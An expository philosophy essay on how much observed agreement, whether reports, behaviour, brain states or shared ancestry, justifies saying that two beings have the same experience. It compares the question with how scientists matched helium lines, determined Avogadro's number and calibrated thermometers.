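# How Many Observations Must Match Before Two Systems Count as Having the Same Experience

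## What "the same experience" means and what can be observed

Two people look at a ripe tomato and both say it looks red. Both could pick it out of a bowl of limes, and both stop their cars at a red light. So far, we know only that they share a word and some behaviour, and neither has ever had the other's view of anything. Most of us would still say that they see the same colour. What else would have to match before anyone could say that they have the same experience? This question in the theory of knowledge is part of what philosophers call the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know what another being thinks or feels, or whether it thinks or feels anything. It arises for any two systems that might have experiences, such as two people or a person and an octopus.

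### One experience, or two of a kind

"The same" has two meanings here that are easily confused. Type sameness means that two experiences are of one kind, or have the same felt character, just as two copies of a novel have the same text. Token sameness means that there is numerically one experience, which two subjects have in common, as two readers might share a single copy of the novel.

Token sameness hardly seems possible between separate brains. The closest thing to a real case is Tatiana and Krista Hogan, twins born in 2006 joined at the head, whom Cochrane (2020) discusses in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*. A thin band of neural tissue connects their thalami, the brain structures that relay signals from most of the senses. When her own eyes are covered, Tatiana can report what someone holds up in front of Krista. Each twin can tell where someone is touching the other's body. When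 an interviewer asked which of them gets the headache, Tatiana answered "both of us".

Cochrane considers two readings. On the sharing reading, the girls have a single pain between them. On the divergence reading, each girl has her own pain, either because the signal branches before it becomes conscious in anyone, or because one girl's pain causes a replica in her sister. He finds no practical way to tell which is right. Close agreement between the girls' descriptions doesn't settle it, because a good replica would produce the same agreement. Differences in behaviour don't settle it either, since two people could share a pain and still attend to it differently. A scan that showed the two brains clearly out of step would favour divergence, but synchronised activity could come from one circuit or two. In principle, one could change how the pain feels to one girl and see whether it changes for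 the other, but neuroscientists have nothing like the control this requires.

Cochrane concludes that the twins probably share some pains. He infers this from the general principle that each bit of conscious content is located where the brain processes it, so shared processing means shared content. Someone who thinks that consciousness consists entirely in the integration of contents across a whole brain will reject this principle. The observations are also limited. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a later paper on the twins, notes that there were no controlled studies of them, and both papers rely on documentaries and newspaper articles. The papers even disagree about which twin says that her sister has a headache in the same clip. Cochrane names Krista, while the later paper names Tatiana.

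Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains that, unlike the twins' brains, are not connected, but are in identical physical states down to the last atom. He asks whether there are two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or only one, which he calls Unification. He argues for Duplication because if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. If the universe is also infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, and then under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain.

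Counting identical experiences as one would also undermine measurement. A reading of 2.7 kelvin for the cosmic background radiation is evidence about its temperature because, if 2.7 is the true value, far more observers get that reading than get 3.1. But under that rule, an infinite universe would contain exactly one of each possible experience of a reading, so each wrong reading would be as common as the right one.

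Some premises imply that two exactly similar experiences are one. Vacchablogga's blog post *The identity of indiscernible experiences* (2019) starts from two billiard balls that are exactly alike but count as two because they are in different places. The blogger argues that a dualist, who holds that experiences are not physical and have no location, cannot use location to distinguish two exactly similar pains and so must count them as one. The blogger finds this absurd and considers it a reason to reject dualism. One could reply that the pains have different owners, but that treats ownership as a brute fact about an experience, which is a substantial commitment.

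*Mostly Overlapping Minds* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a hypothetical case between Bostrom's separate brains and the twins, in which two robots do most of their thinking in one box connected to both. If the robots are conscious and share the experiences that arise in the box, then robot A can have one of those experiences together with a second, and robot B can have it together with a third, although no one has the second and third together. If they are conscious but don't share these experiences, then a process that would produce one experience with a single robot connected produces two when another is connected.

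Bostrom stipulates a perfect match, and he still has to argue for two experiences on other grounds. More matches would not help him or Cochrane. So the question of how many observations must match is about type sameness, and from here on "the same experience" means the same type of experience.

### Three claims of different strength

Saying that two systems have the same experience can mean three things. The weakest claim is that both have some experience. A stronger claim is that their experiences are of the same broad kind, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. The strongest is that their experiences have exactly the same character, so that a shade of red looks the same to both. Each claim implies the weaker ones but is not implied by them, so a stronger claim can never be more probable than a weaker one. Evidence that makes it nearly certain that someone feels something may therefore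 still leave it very uncertain what the feeling is like.

In *The Problem of Knowledge*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer considers a man who says that something looks red to him (UEFAP's *What can we Communicate?* reprints the passage). What the man calls red might be what Ayer would call blue, a colour unlike any Ayer has seen, or nothing Ayer would take for a colour at all. The man experiences something in all three cases. If his red is Ayer's blue, their experiences are of the same broad kind and differ only in their exact character. If it is not a colour, the broad kind differs too.

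Arguments about other minds have mostly been about the modest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thick" doubt, that everybody else might be an automaton, from the "thin" everyday doubt about what somebody is feeling. It adds that past philosophers gave little or no thought to whether answering the thick doubt would help with the thin one. Doubt about the tomato doesn't fit either category well, because someone who has it accepts that the other person has a mind but can't settle the doubt by the ordinary ways of catching out a liar or a flatterer.

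It is closer to a hypothesis that the philosopher Robert Pargetter considered in 1984 and set aside as implausible, that other people have mental states of an entirely different nature from one's own. He also listed two other hypotheses, that God works other people like puppets and that one is unique in having mental states behind one's behaviour. Both challenge the modest claim that other people have mental states at all, so refuting them would not help settle whether two people have the same experience of a tomato.

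The case of the Hogan twins shows why these claims need to be assessed separately. When the two fell while sledging, Tatiana landed on her buttock, and Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but that it didn't hurt. If we take her at her word, both girls felt something from the same injury. Whether the two feelings were of the same kind depends on the grain of the comparison, meaning how finely we sort feelings into kinds.

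### Why telepathy would not help

A person with a headache normally knows about it without consulting any evidence, but everyone else has to rely on what she says and does. The philosopher Alec Hyslop, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that this asymmetry in knowledge generates the problem of other minds.

Ayer argued that even a telepath would face this asymmetry, so it is not a limitation of human equipment. He compared other minds with the past. Nobody now alive can observe the Battle of Hastings, but that is only because of when they happen to live, whereas "it is not an accident that one is not someone else." Telepathy, he wrote, is in this respect "no better than the telephone", because a telepath who felt your pain would have a pain of her own and would still need some reason to think that you had one.

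Witherspoon sets out the logical core of his argument in *From Deflection to Acknowledgment*. To know your experience as directly as you do, I would have to have it, and to have it I would have to be you while remaining myself, which is a contradiction. The weak point is the assumption that an experience can have only one owner. Stanley Cavell, the American philosopher who is Witherspoon's main subject, rejected it. He imagined two brothers, First and Second, where Second suffers whatever First suffers, however far apart they are. When someone whips First, both writhe, and Cavell saw no reason to deny that this is one and the same pain in two bodies.

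Cavell then asked what either brother would learn from sharing a pain. First feels the lash and knows that he is in pain, but he knows that Second is in pain too only because Second has told him or because he has seen Second writhe. Second feels First's pain, but he cannot tell from the feeling that it is someone else's. So Ayer may well have been wrong that people cannot share a pain but right that sharing one would not help them know what the other feels.

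*Shared consciousness and asymmetry* reaches the same result for the actual twins, and more exactly. Even if Tatiana and Krista share one headache, the pain directly justifies Tatiana only in believing that she herself is in pain. To be justified in believing that Krista is in pain, she also needs a background belief that when one of them hurts, the other normally does too. If she gets good evidence that this link has broken, she loses her reason for thinking that Krista is in pain, but Krista keeps hers. Tatiana's justification depends on the background belief even if she never consciously infers anything.

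An ordinary telepath would be in no better position. Another encyclopedia article titled *Other Minds* points out that her grounds for trusting her gift must include its record of matching what she learns by ordinary observation.

Some philosophers hold that we can see another person's anger in her red cheeks and clenched fists, without inferring it. They may be right, but seeing her is still what justifies the onlooker's belief that she is angry, whereas the anger itself justifies her own belief.

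### What there is to observe

An outsider can observe what people say about their experiences, which things they can tell apart, how they behave, and what instruments record from their bodies and brains. In *The Measurement of Consciousness*, Gamez treats reports as indirect measurements, and he counts button presses and any other behaviour that we interpret as a report. He compares reports to the track of bubbles that a particle leaves in a chamber. Physicists see the track but not the particle, and they use a theory to connect the two.

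Gamez says that we can check a person's reports against each other for consistency, but that there is no ultimate way to establish that they are correct. So he assumes, for the purposes of experiment, that reports vary with experience and that people can in principle report every aspect of it.

Reports are the richest of these materials and the hardest to interpret. A child learns "red" when somebody points at red things and says the word. Another child who had a quite different colour experience of tomatoes would learn to apply the word to the same things, so the two would agree that tomatoes are red. Speech is also slow. Experience changes several times a second, so a spoken description partly describes a memory. Gamez proposes flashing a picture for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, asking a single yes-or-no question, then putting the person back into the same state and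 asking another. This addresses the slowness and vagueness of reports, but it doesn't show whether two people who both say "red" are having the same colour experience.

Discriminations and bodily signals do not depend on vocabulary in the same way, but they can occur without any experience. Gamez describes a picture that appears for 30 milliseconds among scrambled images. The viewer is not aware of it, but his skin conductivity changes, and he does better than chance when asked to guess which picture it was. Two viewers might match on both measures even though neither had experienced the picture.

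Ordinary behaviour has the same weakness. Gamez quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio on a patient who froze in mid-sentence, then picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door without responding to his name. Gamez thinks the patient lacked consciousness throughout.

Brain recordings come from nearer the source than reports do, but they don't avoid these difficulties. Researchers find out which activity goes with which experience by recording from people who are reporting, so any error in the reports carries over into the interpretation of the recordings. To get from brains to experiences, Gamez also has to assume that physically identical brains have indistinguishable experiences. He adopts this assumption to set aside the possibility that two people's colours differ while all their reports agree, but whether that can happen is the question in the tomato case. No two people have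 physically identical brains, and although Gamez's further claim that similar brains will have similar experiences is plausible, it doesn't follow from the assumption about identical ones.

### What "how many" leaves out

Suppose our two people go on from the tomato to blood, rubies and fire engines, and agree about the color of a thousand objects in all. Someone whose experiences of red and green had been swapped from birth would have agreed about all thousand too, so the matches are almost no evidence about the exact character of each person's red. The question of how many observations must match has to be split into narrower questions before it can be answered.

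Whether two systems count as having the same experience depends on which aspects count and how accurately they must match. An aspect is one respect in which two systems can be observed and compared, such as a rating, a discrimination or a bodily response. Two people who both call a pain "bad" agree less closely than two who place it at the same point on a fine scale, provided each would choose that point again tomorrow.

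The strength of the evidence also depends on how independent the matches are. The thousand colour names all come from the same few childhood lessons, so once the two people agree about the tomato and the blood, their agreement about the fire engine adds little. A match in something those lessons did not shape would be stronger evidence.

What the matches show depends on which rival hypothesis they are meant to rule out. If two people agree on the colour names of enough objects of similar brightness, that is good evidence against one of them being red-green colour-blind, because a colour-blind person would probably have misnamed at least one. It is no evidence against their colour experiences being swapped, because they would agree on the names in that case too.

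## Arguing from similar bodies and behaviour to similar experiences

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had minds. He answered that they had bodies like his and behaved as he did when he felt something. Most people would probably say the same today. But it is hard to explain why these resemblances are evidence, and even harder to say how much we can conclude from them.

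### Mill's argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the argument in Mill's own words. Split into steps and applied to you and your neighbour, it runs like this:

1. You know from your own case that a body like yours is the "antecedent condition of feelings".
2. You also know from your own case that feelings cause certain acts and outward signs.
3. Your neighbour has a body like yours.
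4. Your neighbour shows the same acts and signs.
5. So your neighbour probably has feelings too.

When you touch a hot stove, your hand hurts and you cry out. When your neighbour touches it, you see the hand on the stove, hear the cry, and infer that they felt pain in between.

Mill wanted to show only that other people have sensations and thoughts, which is the weakest of the three claims about shared experience. But if his argument works, it seems to prove more. Between touching the stove and crying out, you had a pain with a particular feel. If you can infer that your neighbour had any experience at all between the same two events, it seems you can infer a pain with that same feel, because none of the five steps requires you to be vaguer about your neighbour than about yourself. Any limit on what the argument proves has to come from its weaknesses.

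### The conclusion that nobody can check

The philosopher John Wisdom compared the argument to seeing lights behind the blinds across the street, hearing the clatter of cups, and inferring that the people there are having tea. He thought that we know what it would be like to look in on the tea party, but not what it would be like to observe somebody else's mind. *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a university course handout, also quotes the young A. J. Ayer's claim that "no argument can render probable a completely unverifiable hypothesis". Ayer therefore took statements about other people's minds to be about their behaviour, and statements about his own to report private sensations. So "I am in pain" meant one thing to the speaker and another to the hearer, which Ayer later saw was incoherent.

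Defenders of analogy have good replies to the objection that its conclusion can't be checked. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists accept plenty of hypotheses that nobody can check directly. The obstacle for scientists is practical, while the obstacle to checking other minds is logical, but it's hard to see why that should affect how strong the existing evidence is. Being able to collect more evidence later doesn't improve the evidence you have now. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson argued in 1972 that a conclusion you could verify is also one you could refute, so the possibility of checking counts as much against an argument as for it.

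These replies show that an uncheckable conclusion can be probable, but not how probable this one is. A doctor can find out how often a swollen ankle means a fracture by X-raying a few hundred swollen ankles, but nobody can find out in the same way how often two people who both wince feel the same pain, because nobody can check whether they do.

### The single case

Gilbert Ryle thought that an argument from analogy must rest on a correlation that somebody has established independently. Each of us has such a correlation between our own feelings and behaviour, but it comes from only one person. In *Analogies and Other Minds*, Benham quotes John Dupré's complaint that an induction from one case to billions hardly deserves to count as an argument. Dupré said that someone who had come across a single radio would be wrong to conclude that all hard rectangular objects make a noise. We distrust single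 cases because we can't tell whether they are typical, and the sceptic is asking whether you are typical in being conscious.

Ayer, who had by then come to defend analogy, replied that you have far more than one case. You have burned yourself, stubbed your toe and laughed at jokes thousands of times, and each time you could observe the feeling together with the behaviour. Hyslop and Jackson showed why this isn't enough. Some of your behaviour, such as turning over in your sleep, comes with no mental state. So your observations support only the conclusion that many instances of human behaviour come with mental states, which would be true even if half the people in your street felt nothing. The argument has to show that every human body that behaves like yours has mental states behind much of its behaviour, and your sample for that is still one body.

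Richard Sikora divided the question in two in a 1977 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive. He held that an argument for the existence of another mind must rely on the single correlation between your mind and your body, while an argument that certain sorts of experience go with another body can draw on innumerable correlations. You may learn a good deal from stubbing your toe many times about which kind of feeling goes with hopping and swearing, but that still leaves open whether your neighbour's feelings follow the same pattern as yours.

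Hyslop and Jackson themselves accepted that there is only one case but denied that this matters. More cases are needed only when one is not enough to show that one thing causes another, and they thought that a person can establish the link between mental states and behaviour from her own life. For example, you take a painkiller, your headache fades, and you stop rubbing your temples. After enough episodes like this, it would be perverse to think that the headache and the rubbing only happened to coincide.

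Benham gives a different argument for relying on a single case. He says the strength of an argument from analogy depends on how similar two things are, not on how many things one has examined. Chemists can learn about gold from one lump because lumps of gold vary so little. He is right that one case can be enough, but chemists have independent reasons to think lumps of gold are alike, and the dispute is about whether minds are alike in this way.

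The similarities also have to be relevant. Benham observes that you and your table are both three-dimensional and the same distance from San Diego, but nobody infers from this that the table can feel. He admits that it is very hard to say which similarities are relevant without begging the question, and replies that every kind of induction has the same difficulty. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which matches between two people to count.

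Hyslop later proposed an answer that changes the causal link the argument relies on. If you infer from your neighbour's cry that they feel a pain like the one that makes you cry out, you assume that like effects have like causes. This is false in general. A cough can come from a cold or a crumb, and your neighbour's behaviour could have a purely physical cause. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects. Your own case suggests that your brain states cause your feelings, so a similar state in your neighbour's brain should cause a similar feeling. In effect, Hyslop drops Mill's premise about outward signs and rebuilds the argument on the premise about bodies. Behaviour then serves only as evidence of what is happening in the brain.

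This is the strongest version of the argument. Human brains have the same general organisation, so the principle that similar causes have similar effects gives good support to the claim that a burn hurts your neighbour as it hurts you. But the effects should be only as alike as the causes, and no two brains are alike in every detail. Some of the differences may affect how a burn feels. You can learn which ones do only from changes to your own brain, and your brain never turns into your neighbour's. So analogy supports the claim that two systems have the same broad kind of experience, at least when both are people, but it leaves open whether their experiences are exactly alike.

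### Minds as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued that we can justify belief in other minds without relying on our own case. We should believe in them because they best explain how other people behave, just as physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe. Suppose a man shouts, clutches his foot, limps to a chair and asks for ice. The hypothesis that his foot hurts explains all of this and predicts that he will avoid tight shoes tomorrow. David Chalmers wrote in 1996 that we are unlikely to get a better solution to the problem of other minds.

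Some of the three rival explanations that Pargetter listed are easier to reject than others. Two of them add a cause without explaining anything more than the hypothesis that other people have mental states. If God controls other people like puppets, then God has to produce all the same limping and shouting, including whatever shoes the man buys tomorrow, and the hypothesis gives no reason why God should choose that behaviour over any other. If you alone have mental states behind your behaviour, then some second mechanism must produce the same behaviour in billions of other people whose bodies work like yours.

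The third rival, that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from yours, doesn't require any extra mechanism within a person. If your neighbour had a state that was caused by burns, made him cry out and taught him to avoid stoves, but felt nothing like your pain, he would behave just as he does now. This hypothesis is probably as implausible as Pargetter thought, but it does explain the behaviour. It is implausible because someone who resembles you so closely on the outside is unlikely to differ from you so much on the inside, and that is an argument from analogy.

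Andrew Melnyk made a more general objection of this kind in 1994. He argued that people's observable behaviour is not enough to support belief in their minds unless we also use what we know from our own case. The difficulty is clearest for the hurtfulness of pain. You can infer from a man's shouting and limping that something inside him responds to damage and makes him protect his foot, but only your own experience of pain suggests that it hurts. Physicists don't need such first-hand knowledge of electrons, because they ascribe to electrons only the properties that explain what they observe.

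Benham uses Melnyk's point to explain what analogy contributes. One hypothesis is that the man feels pain, and another is that some unfelt state drives his behaviour. Before anyone compares them, each must have a prior probability, which is how probable it is before the new evidence comes in. Your own case raises the prior probability that he feels pain. We can then test that hypothesis by how well it explains further behaviour. Benham concludes that the arguments from analogy and explanation depend on each other, and Melnyk also thought that a complete answer would probably have to combine several approaches.

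A functionalist will object that pain is whatever state plays this role in a person, so anyone who has inferred that role has already inferred the pain and needs no evidence from her own case. Hyslop argued that no theory of mind has an advantage here. Melnyk's objection also seems to survive in a weaker form. Even if functionalism is true, someone has to discover that the state that hurts is the state that plays the role, and the only hurting she can study directly is her own.

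Pargetter's approach has one advantage over Mill's, which is that it can support belief in the minds of animals, or of unusual people, whose behaviour and feelings may be quite unlike one's own. But because the argument works equally well whether or not their feelings resemble one's own, it can hardly show that they do. By itself, it establishes that others have inner states with certain causes and effects. With Melnyk's addition, it supports the claim that these states are experiences of a broad kind, such as pain. It gives no reason to favour one exact character of experience over another when both would produce the same behaviour.

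### Shared behaviour and shared ancestors

These arguments make one's own case seem indispensable, but they don't show how much evidence it provides about other minds. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, asks what must be true for it to provide any. He grants that psychologists may be able to infer mental states from behaviour alone, and asks what it adds to know that you yourself have a certain mental state whenever you behave the same way.

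Sober argues that, without further assumptions, more observations of yourself make no difference. It seems sensible to infer that other people drink water because they are thirsty, since that is usually why you drink. The same kind of inference would be silly if Sober, who walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, concluded that everyone else on the street does too. He compares the problem to drawing coloured balls from two urns. If the urns' contents are independent, you can learn nothing about one from a thousand balls drawn from the other, but if they are correlated, you may learn something from a single ball. Dupré's objection and Ayer's reply were therefore both about the wrong thing, because what matters is whether your mind and your neighbour's are correlated. A sceptic who says they are not is making a factual claim, and needs evidence for it like anyone else.

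Common ancestry could produce such a correlation. Let M be pain, and let A be some other internal state that would also make an animal wince. You wince because of M, and another animal winces because of either M or A. Suppose your distant ancestors didn't wince and had neither state. If you and the animal both have M, it may have evolved only once, in an ancestor you share. If the animal has A instead, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists often prefer the history that requires fewer changes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal has used this reasoning to defend attributing our own mental states to other species that behave as we do.

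Sober doesn't think that simplicity is evidence in its own right, so he derives the result from three assumptions about inheritance:

- A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it.
- No change along a branch of the family tree is either certain or impossible.
- Branches evolve independently once they have split.

If M and A satisfy these assumptions, then, with Self for you and Other for the animal,

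Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A),

where the bar means "given that". Your own pain is then evidence that the animal feels pain too.

The argument works only if both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants make slaves, and so have people, but the practices evolved separately, so we can't infer the ants' psychology from that of human slavery. The argument also fails if different brain states make you and the animal wince. The animal's brain state might be a second way of feeling pain or a way of being in state A, but both possibilities require two evolutionary changes, so neither is simpler.

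Shared ancestry also gives no reason to attribute a more specific mental state than the behaviour requires. Sober's example is whether chimpanzees have beliefs about what others believe. Much of their behaviour resembles what we do with our beliefs about ordinary objects, which is a reason to think they have beliefs of that sort. It is no reason to think they also have beliefs about minds, unless they do something that requires such beliefs. Similarly, wincing may be evidence of pain, but it doesn't require the pain to feel any particular way.

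Shared ancestors are only one kind of common cause. Children speak Korean because their parents do, and if influenza is going round your town, your fever is some evidence that your neighbour has it. But a common cause supports an inference to similar experiences only if it acts on the inner state. Two people agree that tomatoes are red because of lessons they had as children, but those lessons affect only how they use the word "red". If they inherited their colour vision from shared ancestors, that inheritance may have made the experiences themselves alike.

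### The same match between relatives and strangers

Sober shows how to reason about the strength of the evidence, though he gives no figures for it. Each branch of a family tree gets a number for how closely the descendant matches the ancestor, and the correlation between two living things is the product of the numbers along the path that joins them. For example, if two close relatives are joined by two short branches of 0.9 each, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one of them is joined to a distant relative by branches of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, that correlation is only about 0.20. Two systems with no common cause have a correlation of zero.

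Suppose that you wince because of M and meet 1,000 others who also wince. Let q be the share of wincing creatures that have M, and let r be the correlation between your having M and another creature's having it. If you and the others are equally likely to have M, the probability that one of them has it, given that you do, is q + r(1 − q). Knowing that you have M therefore removes a fraction r of your remaining doubt about the other creature. The table uses invented values of r with two starting values of q.

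| Relation to you | Correlation | Others with M, if half of all wincing creatures have it | Others with M, if a tenth have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives | 0.81 | 905 | 829 |
| Distant relatives | 0.20 | 601 | 282 |
| No common cause | 0 | 500 | 100 |

The behaviour is the same in every row. Among close relatives, your own case raises the probability of pain from 10% to 83%. With no common cause, it doesn't change the probability. Sober expects the same for creatures that evolved on another planet, and arguably for computers too, since we built them to behave as they do. He leaves open whether such systems have mental states, but we would have to infer those states from behaviour alone, as psychologists do.

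The obvious difficulty is how to establish the correlation. To find out whether M runs in families, you would look at which individuals have M and how they are related, so you would already need opinions about who has M. Knowing that wincing runs in families is not enough, because M might not be inherited even if wincing is. Sober accepts that you need some tentative opinions about other minds to get started, and replies that he only set out to show that your own case can add to them. That seems fair for pain as a broad kind, where behaviour and what we know of brains support those opinions. The reply helps much less with the exact character of an experience, because someone who doubts whether your red looks like mine has no agreed examples of matching reds from which to estimate the correlation.

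Even a complete family tree might not show that two individuals have the same experience. Common descent explains why nearly everyone has fingerprints, but no two people have the same ones. In the same way, people could well share the capacity for pain through common descent while a burn feels different to each of them.

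## How other sciences establish that two measurements concern the same thing

Scientists often have to decide whether two measurements concern the same thing when they can't inspect the thing itself. In 1868 astronomers found a yellow line in sunlight that matched no known element, and they couldn't collect a sample from the Sun to identify its source. By 1895 chemists were confident that they had the same element, helium, in a glass tube. You can't inspect your neighbour's experience of a burn either. How far the scientists' methods could help with experiences depends on what made those methods work.

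### A line in the Sun and a gas on Earth

A glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which a spectroscope separates into bright lines, and each element has its own set of lines. Physics Today's *Helium discovered* (2016) recounts how the astronomer Jules Janssen saw a yellow line at 587.49 nanometres during the eclipse of 18 August 1868. Norman Lockyer found the same line two months later and labelled it D3 because sodium's D1 and D2 lines are close by. He concluded that it came from an element unknown on Earth, which he and Edward Frankland named helium. In 1895 William Ramsay isolated a gas from a uranium mineral, and its spectrum had the same yellow line.

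This match was already fairly precise. The nearer sodium line is only about 1.5 nanometres away, so an observer with a cruder instrument could have mistaken the solar line for sodium. Then the German physicists Carl Runge and Friedrich Paschen examined Ramsay's gas with a finer spectroscope and found that its yellow line was really two lines, a bright one and a faint companion about 0.03 nanometres away. Astronomers had always recorded the solar line as single. Runge concluded that the gas was not helium unless the solar line was double too. Within weeks, George Ellery Hale in Chicago and William Huggins in London looked at the Sun again with better equipment, and both saw the companion.

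The finer measurement could have ruled out the match, and because it didn't, the match became much stronger. Another element might well have a line near 587.5 nanometres, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that line also had a faint companion at the right distance. Earlier instruments couldn't separate the two lines, so the reports of a single solar line were not exactly wrong. Two people who both rate a pain at seven out of ten may likewise agree only because the scale is coarse.

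A mismatch can also mislead. Runge and Paschen noticed that the lines of the new gas fell into two families and proposed that it was a mixture of two elements. Atomistry's *Helium » History* describes how Ramsay and Morris Travers tested this. They passed an electric discharge through a tube of the gas until the glow changed from orange-yellow to green. If there were two gases, the platinum in the tube should have absorbed more of the one that produced the yellow line. They pumped out the remaining gas, heated the tube to drive the absorbed gas out of the platinum, and switched on the discharge again. The gas behaved exactly as it had at the start.

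They also separated the gas by diffusion into two portions of different densities, but the lighter portion still had all the properties attributed to helium. Physicists later explained the two families of lines by two arrangements of electrons in one kind of atom. So one element can produce a yellow glow and a green one, or two families of lines, and researchers needed experiments on the gas itself to find that out.

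### Thirteen routes to one number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. Nobody could count them one by one, and at the start of the twentieth century some scientists still doubted that physics should rely on molecules at all. The French physicist Jean Perrin worked out N by watching tiny grains jiggle about in water, a motion he attributed to the impacts of molecules. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, then set his results beside values from quite different phenomena. There were thirteen altogether, including these:

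| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| How grains in water thin out with height | 68.3 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 60 (Perrin added a question mark) |
| Light from a hot furnace | 64 |
| Tiny charged spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Rate at which radium disappears | 71 |

The number of atoms in the standard amount of a gas can be calculated from radioactivity. Radium emits helium atoms, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them by the jerks they caused in the needle of an electrical instrument. They found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Other experimenters collected the helium and found that a year's output filled 39 cubic millimetres. The standard amount of a gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much. Multiplying 574,000 by 1.07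 × 10¹⁸ gives roughly 62 × 10²² atoms. The calculation uses no measurements of grains in water or the colour of the sky.

If there were no molecules, we would have no reason to expect these calculations to agree. One could have come out a thousand times larger than another, yet the highest of the thirteen values is only 25% above the lowest. Perrin concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty". *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* (Coko, 2019) describes the thirteen procedures as the best-known part of Perrin's case for atoms.

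The philosopher Wesley Salmon took Perrin to be arguing for a common cause. The blueness of the sky doesn't make radium decay, and neither of them moves grains in water. So when all three yield the same number, the most likely reason is that they have a common cause, molecules. Nancy Cartwright also thought Perrin was reasoning from effects to their cause. Mayo (1986) reports that Cartwright considered this safer than believing a theory on the grounds that it would explain a great deal, because we can test causal claims with controlled experiments.

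The argument depends on the phenomena being different. If Perrin had repeated one experiment on grains thirteen times, a mistake in his assumptions about grains would have skewed all thirteen results in the same way, and they would still have agreed. Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science* says that many philosophers drew from the case the general principle that results must come from different domains and different experimental methods.

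By that standard, Perrin had fewer than thirteen separate matches. Four of his values came from radioactivity, and all four were proportional to a count of helium atoms obtained by much the same methods. If those methods had overcounted by a tenth, all four values would have been a tenth too high and would still have agreed with one another. The agreement among the thirteen values was also stronger evidence that the methods measured the same quantity than that they measured it accurately. The modern value of N is 60.2 in the table's units, but eleven of the thirteen values are above it, and their average is about 66.

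Einstein had also calculated N from the viscosity of sugar solutions, but his value didn't match the others. According to the commentary on his *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* in the edition of his papers, he suggested in 1909 that Perrin try the method on his own suspensions. Jacques Bancelin did the experiment in Perrin's laboratory the following year, and the results disagreed with Einstein's formula. A colleague of Einstein's then found a mistake in the derivation. The corrected formula gave 65.6, which the commentary describes as close to the values from other methods.

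This shows how useful disagreement can be, but scientists who look for mistakes only in the results that stand out will end up with more agreement than the evidence supports. Einstein's correction was legitimate because anyone could check the mathematics. It would be much harder to justify explaining away every pair of people whose reports failed to match.

### What the agreement depends on

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, rejects the usual story. He points out that none of Perrin's observations counts as a measurement of N unless we already assume a good deal of molecular theory. To get N from grains in water, for example, Perrin had to assume that a visible grain has the same average energy as a single molecule, and he offered this only as a plausible hypothesis. He also assumed from the start that matter consists of particles.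 According to van Fraassen, Perrin instead showed that experimenters could determine every important quantity in the theory, and that different ways of determining each one gave the same value.

A measurement can contradict the theory it relies on, so this reliance need not be circular. Van Fraassen illustrates this with the gas law PV = RT, in which pressure times volume equals temperature times an unknown constant R. Suppose we first measure a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30. We use the law to calculate that R is 0.2. If the pressure is then 3 and the volume 1, the law requires a temperature of 15, and a reading of 11 would refute the law.

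The molecular theory failed tests like this. If molecules are smooth, hard spheres, the ratio between a gas's two specific heats should be about 1.67. Experiments gave 1.4, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this result overturned the whole hypothesis.

Perrin showed how to state his results without mentioning molecules. If thirteen equations all contain N, we can eliminate it and keep twelve that connect only observable quantities. One of them predicts how fast tiny spheres will spread through water from the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace. Similarly, someone who doubted that two people ever have the same experience could accept every correlation between their ratings, choices and bodily reactions without mentioning experiences. Perrin replied that nobody would have found the laws connecting furnaces and spheres without thinking about molecules. That is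 true, but it doesn't refute someone who uses the laws and stays neutral about what lies behind them.

Who is right doesn't much matter for the narrower question of whether the thirteen procedures measured the same quantity. Van Fraassen accepts that they gave values that agreed, and that Perrin's work ended the search for a rival to atomic theories of matter. But his objection shows that different kinds of measurement support one another only if some theory connects each of them to the same hidden quantity. For example, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium don't look like evidence about the same number until somebody has worked out the equations that link each of them to it.

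### Thermometers without a standard

Scientists had to decide which thermometers to trust before they could connect temperature to a well-tested theory. The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a history of how they did it, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on his book, explains the difficulty. We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law relating the height to the temperature, but to test that law we would already have to know the temperature.

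Thermometers set to agree at two fixed points can still disagree at every temperature in between. Suppose you mark several thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the distance between the marks into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

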